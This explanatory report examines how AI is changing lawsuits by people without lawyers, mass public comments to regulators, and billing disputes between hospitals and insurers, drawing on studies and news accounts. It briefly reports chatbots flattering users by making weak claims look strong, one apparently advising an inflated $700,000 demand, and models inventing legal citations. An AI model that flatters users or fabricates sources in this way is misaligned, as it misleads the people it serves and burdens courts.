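*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) finds a similar rise in a separate analysis of 2.8 million filings. By the last quarter of fiscal 2025, plaintiffs without lawyers were bringing 22.3% of cases. The paper then compares 12,842 individual complaints filed without lawyers in civil rights cases and a group of other cases based on federal statutes.

Cohen-Sasson scored each complaint on three features of AI prose instead of using a commercial detector. The features were sentences of even length, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also scored high, so the study subtracted that baseline. The net AI share was 13.9% among complaints that plaintiffs wrote freely and 4.3% among those on court forms.

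The flagged complaints look more professional, with a median of 6 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in unflagged complaints from the same period. But judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged cases that had ended and 53.6% of the unflagged ones. The flagged cases were also more likely to end before the defendant had answered (47.8% against 39%). Plaintiffs won 3 of the 47 flagged cases that reached a clear judgment (6.4%) and 8.4% of the unflagged ones, but 47 cases are too few to show much about whether AI helps or hurts a plaintiff's chance of winning.

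Shah and Levy found little change in outcomes overall. The two results are compatible, because if a fifth of complaints have a dismissal rate 7.5 points higher than the rest, the overall rate rises by only 1.5 points. Shah and Levy also found that cases took as long as they did before the pandemic. Both studies have more data on cases that end quickly, because many recent cases are still open.

Cohen-Sasson suggests several reasons why the flagged cases do worse. Chatbots are good at adding citations, but judges mainly want specific facts that make a claim plausible. Easier drafting may also lead people to file weaker cases, and a chatbot that agrees with its user can make a poor claim look strong. The study's data can't separate these explanations, so it's unclear whether AI weakens the presentation of the cases or they were weak to begin with.

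Most of the new plaintiffs do not seem to sue habitually. In the sample, 79.4% of flagged complaints came from someone who had not appeared in it before, compared with 70.2% of unflagged ones. The new plaintiffs are not especially poor either, as the share of pro se plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. But pro se filings grew by 55%, so these rates imply that the number with waivers still rose by about 30%.

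### What it costs the other side

Employment suits that people file with AI and without a lawyer (pro se) can cost 10% to 15% more to defend than a typical employment claim, according to Kristin White, who defends employers at the law firm Fisher Phillips (Strom, 2026, *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*). The plaintiffs ask for larger settlements, file more motions and fight harder over documents. White's firm counted 49% more pro se employment suits in 2025 than the year before. Another defence lawyer, Minh Vu, said she got responses to her filings within an hour. These estimates and accounts come from lawyers who work for defendants, and nobody has published a systematic study of defence costs.

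A plaintiff with a chatbot pays almost nothing for another motion, while the defendant may pay a lawyer for hours of work to answer it. This resembles the case in the raffle model where only one party can increase its effort easily, except that a defendant who gives up can lose the case by default. Many defendants will prefer to settle, since paying $10,000 to end even a baseless claim saves money if a defence would cost $40,000.

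Defendants also use AI. According to LAist's *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* (2026), lawyers for a former homeowner found invented cases in the insurer's filings. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Georgetown Law's reply adds that companies use AI to file debt-collection suits in bulk and often win because the debtor never responds. The Stanford figures for Santa Clara and San Francisco exclude these suits.

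British public bodies describe a similar burden from complaints, which people can make without going to court. TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'* reported in November 2026 that complaints to councils and other authorities had grown sharply in number and length. Many staff blame chatbots, and they have no extra budget for the work. Some complaints cite nonexistent or irrelevant sources, which someone then has to check. An adviser to law firms told the Law Gazette of a "flood" of AI-generated content in the family courts from people without lawyers. These accounts come from people who handle the paperwork. Comparing the share of complaints upheld before chatbots with the share upheld now would help show whether the extra ones have merit.

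### Claims that people could not afford to bring

High legal fees keep good claims out of court as well as bad ones. Suppose someone has a $10,000 claim under a federal consumer law and a 60% chance of winning. The claim is worth $6,000 on average, so paying a lawyer $15,000 to bring it isn't worthwhile. With a chatbot, the main expense is the court's $405 filing fee, so suing becomes worthwhile. But a $10,000 claim with a 5% chance of winning, worth $500 on average, also becomes worth filing.

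Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager, sued four universities that rejected his son, alleging discrimination against Asian American applicants. He told Law360 Pulse that he had first approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations. No lawyer would take the cases, so Zhong and his son drafted the complaints with AI. A judge has since allowed part of one case to continue after a motion to dismiss, though Zhong may still lose.

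AI can also make a court's work easier. *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (Kim, 2026) reports that Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, says she gets through motions drafted with AI faster than ones people write themselves. She has to watch for invented cases, but she understands the arguments better. The time needed to screen each page may therefore fall even as the number of pages grows. But AI can make cases harder to settle by raising plaintiffs' expectations. In a case before Allison Goddard, a magistrate judge in California, a plaintiff who had slipped in a shop asked for $700,000, far more than the case was worth, apparently on ChatGPT's advice.

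Shah and Levy's counts offer some support for the access-to-justice argument. Among pro se cases that closed within 180 days, settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to over 900, and dismissals from about 1,200 to over 2,500. The added cases therefore produced about one settlement for every 2.5 dismissals, slightly better than the old ratio of one to three. Georgetown Law's reply similarly notes that pro se litigants now lose less often and settle more often, but it omits that judges also dismiss slightly more of their cases. A settlement may mean that the plaintiff had a good claim, or only that the defendant wanted to avoid legal fees.

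Better data on the merits of complaints would help settle this. Experienced lawyers could read a random sample of complaints from before and after ChatGPT, without knowing the outcome or whether AI was involved, and judge whether each described a real legal wrong. Classifying the reasons for dismissal would separate people who had no claim from people who had one and presented it badly. James Tyminski, a defence lawyer, told Law360 Pulse about a plaintiff who seems to belong to the second group. She filed five or six very long amended complaints, probably with AI, until the court threw out the whole case. He thought she would have recovered something with a lawyer.

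Settlement amounts would also help, if researchers could compare them with what the defence would have cost. Researchers could ask plaintiffs whether they had tried to hire a lawyer and whether they would have sued without AI. The best evidence would come from an experiment in which a court's self-help centre offered an AI tool to some visitors at random, then tracked who sued, what they recovered, and how many hours the court and the other side spent on each case.

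### How courts have responded

Invented citations have been the most visible problem for courts. In 2023 a Manhattan judge sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material. It held 712 decisions by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and more than 2,000 by November 2026, according to Hicks. Most of the decisions involve people without lawyers.

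Many judges have issued standing orders, which set rules for every case before them, and most federal district courts now require lawyers to certify whether they used AI. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* observes that fake citations have persisted despite these orders and ethics training. Penalties have grown. Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reports that a federal court ordered an Oregon lawyer to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs.

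Sanctions probably deter lawyers, who can lose their licences, more than they deter people who represent themselves. By March 2026, US courts had fined at least 24 such litigants for their use of AI. In the largest such case, the law firm Arnold & Porter asked for more than $210,000 for time spent checking fake citations and answering bad-faith filings. The judge awarded just over $66,000, and the plaintiff then appealed with a 456-page brief.

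Software can check citations, but it makes mistakes too. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested five models on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with planted errors. GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger models, caught 84.4% of the errors. Its overall score implies that roughly six in ten of its warnings were false alarms, each of which someone would have to look into. Litigants without subscriptions to commercial legal databases also have a harder time checking their own citations.

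Legislators are considering whether to hold AI companies responsible. A bill in New York would bar chatbots from posing as lawyers. The insurer Nippon Life has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT practised law without a licence when it helped a woman reopen a case she had already settled. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is not a person and does not practise law.

Courts could also use AI to process more cases. Federal guidance prohibits judges from drafting opinions with AI, but more than 60% of federal judges have used it at least once (Saxena, 2026, *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*). One promising use is checking default judgments, which courts grant when the person sued doesn't respond. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) audited 188 debt-collection cases in which a Los Angeles court had granted a default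 judgment. The court should have refused the judgment in 4% of the cases and awarded less in another 10%. AI assistance cut reviewers' errors by up to 62% and their time by up to 34% on the checks that required the most searching through documents.

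## Automated lobbying and mass public comments

Before a US agency makes a rule, it usually has to publish a draft and let anyone respond with a *public comment*. The federal Administrative Procedure Act lets people submit "data, views, or arguments", and courts have held that agencies must answer significant comments. California has similar requirements for its state agencies, and its local boards must let the public speak at their regular meetings. Many rules cost one group money for the benefit of another, and comments are a cheap way to fight over those rules.

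Legally, a comment's weight depends on its content, so one letter showing that a required test doesn't work should carry more weight than 10,000 that only state opposition. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 federal agencies since 2016 and used language models to match them to changes in the rules. Agencies took up the wording of 11% of the comments on provisions they modified and 26% of the comments on provisions they added. These figures exclude comments on provisions that stayed the same, so the rate across all comments is lower. People who checked a sample of the matches rejected about a fifth of them.

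The number of comments can still matter because the decision-makers are often politicians. The board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, includes mayors and city council members. Most items on its agenda draw only a handful of comments, so board members can take thousands of emails as coming from thousands of angry voters.

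### The South Coast campaign

In June 2025 the board voted 7 to 5 to reject two rules meant to shift sales of furnaces and water heaters from gas to electric. The rules would have set manufacturers sales targets for electric models, rising from 30% in 2027 to 90% by 2036, and charged them fees on gas models. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. They had drawn more than 20,000 emails in opposition.

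The emails came through CiviClick, which markets itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of the Los Angeles Times investigation, identifies the organiser as Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant. Klink is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the owner of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the campaign.

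Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that district staff contacted 172 of the people named as senders. Of the five who replied, two had sent the emails and three knew nothing about them. A coalition of California local governments later told legislators that "many" people had been unaware of the emails, but only three had said so, under 2% of those contacted. If everyone who didn't reply had also been impersonated, the share would be 99%. The true share could be almost anywhere between those figures.

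Staff also noticed that one email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule his own agency had written. Several emails came from a single CiviClick address under different people's names, though that might just be how the platform sends mail for its users.

It is also unclear whether AI wrote the emails. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denies using it in this campaign, but confirms that the company offers clients AI to personalise messages. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the district examined language patterns and metadata and found the emails suspect, but did not definitively conclude that AI had generated them. Clevinger says the company approached more than half a million people from its database. About one in 25 would have had to respond to produce 20,000 emails, and a one-click form might achieve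 that response rate without AI.

The effect on the vote is just as uncertain. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced it. Klink, a consultant with an obvious interest in saying so, said in a sponsored article that the platform "made the ultimate difference". Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026), a first-hand account of the meeting, reports that many board members cited concerned citizens when explaining their votes. But about 250 people also joined the meeting to give their views, and Klink counts almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups among the opponents. The local US attorney had threatened to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court. Two changed votes would have reversed the result, and the public record doesn't show how board members would have voted without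 the emails.

Environmental groups and 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general and several district attorneys to investigate. Takemura reports that no formal investigation had begun as of mid-March 2026. The rules went back to a committee, with no date for another vote.

A smaller campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area used Speak4, another platform that advertises AI. CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* says a group organised by the Bay Area Council, a business association, used Speak4 to email the region's air district. At least 10 of the emails carried the names of people who had not agreed to send them. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, puts the total at 85 or more. In spring 2026 the district's staff recommended delaying a rule on gas water heaters by a year.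 Chevron, a member of the Council, gave the Council about $150,000 that quarter. Neither answered Green's questions about the money.

### Impersonation, organising and disguise

These cases mix three practices. *Impersonation*, sending a comment in someone's name without their consent, is the only one that is plainly fraud, and it doesn't require AI. In *Is AI Good for Democracy?*, on Schneier on Security, the security researcher Bruce Schneier recalls that during a 2017 fight over internet regulation, broadband providers orchestrated millions of fraudulent comments to the Federal Communications Commission, and a 19-year-old student submitted millions for the other side. Both used software that looks primitive today. Impersonation may still be hard to prosecute. Nichols, who chaired California's Air Resources Board for 17 years, calls for investigations in *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding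 public agencies with fake comments*, but acknowledges that the law on using a person's name this way may not be clear enough.

Making it easy for real supporters to write to officials is an ordinary part of politics. Earthjustice asks readers of *Tell Bay Area air regulators to protect home appliance rules* to send the air district a letter in favour of the rules, and anyone who sends it and means it is a real supporter. But the easier it is to write, the harder it is to interpret the number of letters. Suppose 200 residents would object to a rule if writing took half an hour, and 20,000 would if it took ten seconds. Both numbers are accurate, but a board used to letters that take half an hour will overestimate how strongly the 20,000 feel. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator, told Planning Magazine that public engagement depends on "some friction, some effort", which AI could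 reduce to zero.

AI can also hide the fact that many letters come from one source by wording each letter differently. Spangher and colleagues group near-identical comments with MinHash, an algorithm that estimates how much two texts overlap in their short runs of words or characters. It puts a thousand copies of a form letter into one group, but if a model rewrites the letter a thousand times, the versions may share so few phrases that they look like separate comments. Even if every signer agrees with the letter, officials would then wrongly think that a thousand people came up with the objection independently.

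### What California's new law covers

Cabaldon's bill, SB 1159, passed the Assembly 74–0 and the Senate 37–0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). The governor signed it on 30 September 2026. Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), AI systems are not "persons" or "members of the public" under state laws on public records, open meetings, rulemaking and environmental review. The law also bans knowingly using AI to falsely represent that a real person contacted an agency. People may use AI for their own comments as long as the volume is "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person".

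The law might not have stopped the South Coast campaign. It bans impersonation only when done with AI, so the ban would not apply if Clevinger's denial is true. And if 20,000 residents each approve one AI-written email, each is sending an ordinary number of emails, even if a single consultant arranged them all.

Agencies may check for AI with tools that another California law requires AI companies to provide. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis of the bill, describes those tools as detecting AI in audio, images and video, so they would not help with emails. According to the analysis, no agency was treating AI systems as people, so the effect of the new definition is also unclear.

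Two civil liberties groups opposed the bill. The First Amendment Coalition feared that an agency could declare someone an AI and ignore their comment or records request. Oakland Privacy noted that people may speak at local meetings under an alias, and that officials would probably have to intrude on speakers' privacy to work out who is human.

### Whether the race helps citizens

Schneier describes public comments as one of many AI arms races, along with those in courts, journals and hiring. People use AI to write more and longer comments, agencies need AI to read them, and either side's advantage is likely to be temporary. The companies selling AI profit whichever side is ahead, like the seller in the adoption dilemma, who collects fees from both sides.

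But he also thinks such races can help people who had little chance of being heard. Most people don't have time to learn the details of a rule, so mass campaigns used to produce vague letters that agencies could easily dismiss. AI makes it easy for people to write about the specific provision that affects them. In Britain, a service called Objector scans planning applications, ranks the possible grounds for objection and drafts letters and speeches. The couple who designed it estimate they spent hundreds of hours trying to navigate the planning process themselves. Experts warn that the service could bring the planning system to a halt.

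Individuals seem to need this kind of help. In the DOCKET data, law firms frame 67% of their comments in legal terms, and industry frames 63% of its comments in economic terms. These are the terms agencies have to address, but individuals frame only 5% of their comments in legal terms and 7% in economic terms.

Spangher and colleagues also tested what models write when asked only to comment on a proposed rule. Across 558 rulemakings, only 18% to 30% of the models' claims matched something a real commenter had said. The models commented on nearly every provision, while people concentrated on a few. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, opposed proposals outright in 5% of its claims, compared with 30% of people's claims. Only 0.8% of its claims drew on personal experience, compared with 5.8% of people's. Most of the models wrote comments that agreed more with government and industry commenters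 than with labour unions, and telling them to write as a particular group did not fix this.

These results apply mainly to comments generated in bulk. The models had no user's experience to draw on, and someone who tells a chatbot how a rule would affect their farm will probably get a comment that describes those effects. Newer models may also do better. But a campaign that generates comments from a short prompt is likely to give the agency little information it can use, and the agency still has to pay to read them.

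### How common it is

Good measurements of AI use in comments are scarce. Schneier cites a 2025 estimate that a fifth of public submissions to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau involved AI, though these were probably consumers' complaints about financial companies rather than comments on rules. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that energy projects and green regulations have drawn high volumes of comments, "often generated with the help of automation tools and artificial intelligence". In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails sent through CiviClick in support of a gas pipeline and found that the supposed senders knew nothing about the emails. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes seemingly fake comments against renewable energy in several US communities.

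Legislators use AI too. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) found at least one AI-generated paragraph in over 15% of motions in the UK parliament and over 9% in Sweden's. A motion counts if even one paragraph is flagged, so false positives could inflate these figures.

There is even less evidence on how lobbying firms use AI in their daily work, such as drafting amendments or preparing for meetings. The South Coast campaign is the best-documented case of a lobbyist using one of these platforms, and the platform denies that AI was involved. Green found Chevron's payment through lobbying disclosures but could not determine from them what the Council did with the money.

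### How agencies sort comments

At least seven US federal agencies report using AI to help analyse public comments. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) says that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses it to judge whether each commenter supports a proposal, and that the Department of Transportation uses it to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. This creates a legal risk because agencies must show the reasoning behind a rule, and nobody can fully explain how most AI systems reach their conclusions.

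Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, had four models sort 1,260 comments on a rule about which foods shops must stock to accept food stamps. The models correctly identified support or opposition 93% to 96% of the time on a sample of 150 comments that people had labelled, but they disagreed much more about the arguments. GPT-5.4 divided the comments into 237 themes on average and Mistral Medium into 137. Any two models' lists of themes shared only about 3% of their labels, partly because the models gave the same idea different names. The deepest disagreements disappeared when the models used a fixed list of 17 categories, but Najera and colleagues argue that the list only hid them, since some comments make several arguments at once.

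The models are therefore most reliable at counting the comments on each side, which should matter least in law, and less reliable at picking out the arguments an agency has to answer. Human review can help. In a workflow for environmental reviews at PNNL, a US national laboratory, AI splits letters into separate points and categorises them, then experts correct the results. This saves less time than full automation, and a very large number of comments would use up some of the saving.

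### What checks cost genuine commenters

The South Coast district has considered a secure portal and human verification for every comment. When it contacted 172 people to check their emails, only two confirmed them. If the district had contacted everyone and counted only confirmed emails, about 230 of the 20,000 would have remained at that rate, even if all of them were real. Asking people to confirm when they submit would probably exclude fewer real comments, but it wouldn't catch an impersonator who supplies an email address they control.

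Every extra step also puts off some genuine commenters. Kelly Hickler, a planner who co-wrote a guide to public comments, told Planning Magazine that online comments brought in people who have disabilities, work shifts or look after children. Some of them may stay away if they have to hand over personal data that could leak. She prefers light checks, such as asking for a ZIP code, but a campaign with a database of names and addresses can pass those too. Nader Afzalan, who teaches at Berkeley, suggests verifying people first and then letting them comment anonymously.

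Ireland's Commissioner for Environmental Information, whose office hears appeals over requests for environmental data, stopped accepting appeals by email in April 2026 and now takes them only by web form or post. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) quotes the internal discussion. Staff hoped the form's word limit would reduce long AI-written appeals and make the real point easier to find. One official noted that people could still paste AI text into the form, and another worried about accessibility. Each appeal already cost €50, and the office said it had no evidence of automated appeals. Its problem was long and inaccurate text from real people, which an identity check would not have fixed.

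A board also can't learn how many residents object to a rule by verifying commenters' identities, because comments come only from people who heard about the rule and chose to write. A survey of about 1,000 randomly chosen residents would estimate the share opposed to within about three percentage points if most of them answered, and no campaign could add names to it. The board could then read the comments for their facts and arguments.

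## Hospitals and insurers using AI against each other over bills

US hospitals and health insurers dispute bills with each other every day, and both now use AI to do it. Any money a hospital wins comes from the insurer, which passes the cost on through higher premiums.

### From a hospital stay to a payment

Doctors and nurses write notes on the patient's condition and treatment. Coders or software translate the notes into standard codes, and the hospital sends the codes to the insurer in a claim. The insurer reviews the claim and pays it, denies it, or pays for a cheaper code than the hospital billed (*downcoding*). The hospital can appeal. Some treatments also need the insurer's approval in advance (*prior authorisation*).

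The codes on a bill determine how much the insurer pays. For a hospital stay, insurers usually pay a fixed amount based on the stay's diagnosis-related group. Many groups have tiers, and a secondary diagnosis, such as kidney disease in someone admitted for a stroke, can move the stay into a higher tier. Doctor visits have five levels, and more complex visits pay more. Billing for a higher tier or level than the patient's condition justifies is called *upcoding*.

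Suppose a woman gives birth, and a blood test the next day shows mild anaemia. An *AI scribe*, which listens to conversations between doctors and patients, drafts the notes. Medical coding software scans the notes and lab results and suggests adding a diagnosis of anaemia from blood loss, which raises the price of the stay from $12,000 to $14,000. The insurer's software finds no record of a transfusion and pays $12,000. The hospital's AI drafts an appeal citing the blood test, the insurer's AI sorts the appeal into a queue, and a reviewer asks for more records. The woman has been home for weeks by then, and the dispute doesn't affect her care.

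### The Blue Cross estimate

In March 2026 the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* estimated that AI and more aggressive coding might account for about $2.3 billion in added spending, including $663 million for inpatient care and at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care. The association is a federation of insurers that cover one in three Americans, so its members gain if regulators come to distrust hospitals' billing codes.

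The inpatient research comes from the association's data partner. Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, analysed claims for hospital stays from April 2022 to March 2025. They compared actual spending in 2024–2025 with what insurers would have paid if the mix of complex and simple stays had not changed since 2022–2023. They found that inpatient spending per member rose by about 9% from 2023 to 2024 among plans with 62 million members, and attributed about a fifth of that rise to coding.

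They also looked for patients whose codes had become more serious but whose treatment had not. Their main example is anaemia from blood loss after childbirth, which doctors often treat with a transfusion. The table compares the hospitals where each kind of code grew fastest with the rest.

| | April–June 2022 | January–March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays coded as complex, fastest-growing 10% of hospitals | 46.8% | 59.8% |
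| Stays coded as complex, other hospitals | 51.2% | 55.4% |
| Births coded with anaemia, hospitals with over 30% growth | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Births with a transfusion, same hospitals | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Births coded with anaemia, other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Births with a transfusion, other hospitals | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The fast-growing hospitals started well below the others, so some of them may have been catching up after years of under-coding. Reaching the others' 8.2% would account for about half of their increase in anaemia codes, and the other half took them far above that rate. Transfusions at these hospitals also rose by half, though from a very low rate, while anaemia codes tripled.

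One Blue Cross insurer audited births at a hospital system where anaemia codes had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% of maternity admissions. Fewer than 20% of the cases it reviewed met the clinical criteria. This is strong evidence of upcoding at that system, but the system was one of the most extreme in the country, and the insurer's own obstetrician took part in the review.

Wennberg and colleagues didn't observe which hospitals used AI, but infer its role from the timing and from press releases by hospitals and software vendors. The association adds that one hospital's complexity rating rose by 6.7% after it announced it was adopting AI, compared with 0.9% at others in the state, but one hospital can't show the typical effect. The anaemia codes account for only $22 million, about 1% of the $2.3 billion. The outpatient figure makes up most of the total, and the inpatient study doesn't include an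 explanation of how the association calculated it.

Hospitals were also upcoding long before they had generative AI. *Upcoding Linked to Up to Two-Thirds of Growth in Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges* (Crespin, 2024) found that stays in the highest tiers rose by 41% in five states between 2011 and 2019, but would have risen by only 13% without changes in coding. The difference was associated with $14.6 billion in hospital payments in 2019.

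In September 2026 the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association estimated that its plans had paid $942 million more for similar care. The analysis, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *BCBSA* (2026), linked about 70% of this to secondary diagnoses, some of which may rest on a single lab result, making them easy for AI to find. According to Muoio's *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (2026), Razia Hashmi, the association's vice president of clinical affairs, conceded that there might be "an element of correct coding" but thought upcoding was more likely.

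### The hospitals' reply

The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026), published in August, calls such claims unsubstantiated. It argues that AI makes coding more accurate, that coding guidelines have changed, and that hospital patients are sicker because the population is ageing and simpler cases have moved to outpatient clinics. It cites a 5% rise between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, a standard measure of how sick patients are. But this index is calculated from the same diagnosis-related groups that hospitals bill for, so it would also rise if hospitals coded more aggressively and patients were no sicker. An ageing population is also unlikely to explain why anaemia after childbirth tripled at some hospitals and barely changed at others.

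Better record-keeping is a more plausible explanation. Shawn Stack of the Healthcare Financial Management Association points out in its *Payer study* (2026) that doctors often treat anaemia after childbirth with iron or just monitor it. A hospital that began recording mild cases would therefore report more anaemia without giving more transfusions.

Lab results could settle much of the dispute over whether hospitals are upcoding or correcting earlier under-coding. Reviewers could apply one definition of anaemia to births from before and after a hospital installed coding software, without knowing the date or the bill. Suppose the share of mothers coded as anaemic rose from 4% to 12%. If 12% met the definition in both periods, the hospital had been under-coding. If only 4% did, the additional codes are upcoding. Researchers would also need to know when each hospital installed its software to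 compare early and late adopters.

### What AI scribes do to billing

Researchers in academic studies of AI scribes have the advantage of knowing which doctors had one. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared 698 physicians at the University of California San Francisco who adopted a scribe with 867 who didn't, over 1.2 million visits. Each week, adopters billed 1.81 more relative value units (the units Medicare uses to price doctors' services) than the others, worth about $3,044 a year per physician. Much of the increase probably came from seeing more patients (0.8 more a week), since billing per visit rose by only 0.04 units. Insurers did not deny a larger share of adopters' claims. Physicians chose whether to use a scribe, so other differences between the two groups may have affected the results.

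*AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) found larger effects at a hospital network that gave its physicians access to AI scribes at different times. Output rose by about 35 units a month. The paper reports this as roughly 20%, but it is about 15% of the earlier average given there. Physicians had five or six more appointments a month and about three more visits at the top two levels. Aslim and colleagues say these gains reflect care that patients actually received, because scribes record visits more fully. They did not review the visits to check this, and a fuller record can also support upcoding.

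Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* covers six health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the top two levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for returning patients and 12 to 20 points for new ones. This is weak evidence about AI's effect, because the study has no comparison group, the coding rules changed in 2021, and scribes spread mainly late in the period.

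Trilliant thinks doctors used to under-code, partly for fear of fraud charges. It also points out that insurers could check a claim against the scribe's recording of the visit, though the network that Aslim and colleagues studied keeps its recordings for only 30 days.

### How insurers respond

In October 2025 the insurer Cigna began automatically paying many visits billed at level 4 or 5 at one level lower unless the notes clearly supported the higher level (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, *Policy brief*, 2025). The American Hospital Association objects that such programmes often cut payments without anyone reading the medical record, which forces doctors to file appeals that they often win. Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* finds that many insurers don't document how accurate their models are.

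Insurers can also cut rates for everyone, including doctors who never used AI. Suppose AI scribes lead nine out of ten practices to bill $110 for a visit they used to bill at $100, and insurers respond by cutting all rates by 9%. The nine are back at about $100, while the tenth gets $91 for the same work. This gives the tenth practice a strong reason to buy a scribe too, as in the adoption dilemma. The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) warns that insurers' responses may hurt practices and hospitals without these tools, which tend to be small, rural or independent.

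The Peterson report summarises a January 2026 workshop with leaders from hospitals, insurers, technology firms and federal agencies, so it mostly records their views. Insurers at the workshop said billing rose as soon as doctors switched on AI tools. The report also cites a hospital system where a scribe raised revenue by $1,004 per provider per month, about four times the San Francisco figure, but the $1,004 comes from a report on the scribe vendor's customers.

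Several participants described "bot wars" over prior authorisation, in which automated questions and answers multiply the messages about each request. One hospital-side participant complained that "Bots don't get tired of asking questions".

Some of this extra activity may help patients. In Medicare Advantage, the part of Medicare that private insurers run, patients and doctors appeal only about 12% of denials but win 82% of those appeals. The cases people choose to appeal are probably stronger than average, but if AI makes appeals easy, some patients will get treatment they would otherwise have gone without. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* notes that patients can already use AI to appeal denials. Prior authorisation may also cut medical and drug spending by as much as 5%, though some of that saving could come from patients missing care they needed.

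### Why cheaper claims can cost more

In the childbirth example, the disputed $2,000 is a *transfer*, like the monopoly profit in Tullock's example. The *resource cost* is the staff time and computing that both sides use to argue about it. If each side spends $150, the dispute uses up $300 whoever wins.

The Blue Cross figure of $2.3 billion is an estimate of a transfer. Even if all of it came from upcoding, it would not measure waste, though it would matter to the employers and patients who pay it. Nobody has a good count of the resources hospitals and insurers use to win or resist the transfer. Wennberg and colleagues cite one coding vendor that advertises a return of five to one. If that is accurate, a hospital spends $1 for every $5 it gains, and the insurer then spends money of its own trying to get the $5 back.

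Cheaper processing can raise total administrative costs if it leads to enough extra activity. The Peterson report puts each round of a prior authorisation request at $40 to $50 for the insurer and $20 to $30 for the provider, or about $70 in total. For example, if 1,000 requests take 1,200 rounds, they cost $84,000. If AI cuts the cost of a round to $30 but increases the number of rounds to 3,000, they cost $90,000. The report found no evidence so far that AI had lowered the average cost per claim once the price of the software was included.

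Medical spending can also rise while administrative costs fall. A coding tool might save $5 of staff time on a claim and raise the payment by $100. If nobody contests the claim, society saves $5 of resources, but the insurer pays the extra $100 and premiums go up. Mehmet Oz, who runs Medicare, expects AI to "turbocharge" billing and raise costs in the short term, but he thinks the long-term savings will be worth it (Hughes 2026, *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*).

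### Possible truces

Shared criteria would remove some disputes. Four large US insurers together require prior authorisation for more than 5,000 procedure codes, but only 3% of those codes require it at all four. A federal rule will require Medicare Advantage and several other kinds of plan to let doctors' software look up the requirements and receive decisions electronically by January 2027. Optum, a health services company, reported 88% fewer appeals and 68% fewer denials for missing information in a trial of a similar system for prescriptions at the Cleveland Clinic. The federal rule standardises how insurers share their criteria but lets each keep its own definition of medical necessity, so the hardest disputes will remain.

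Participants in the Peterson workshop generally supported adjusting prices as well. If insurers set a tier's price when hospitals recorded anaemia only in severe cases, that price will be too high once hospitals also record mild cases, even if every code is accurate. But lowering the price for the whole tier would underpay hospitals for the severe cases.

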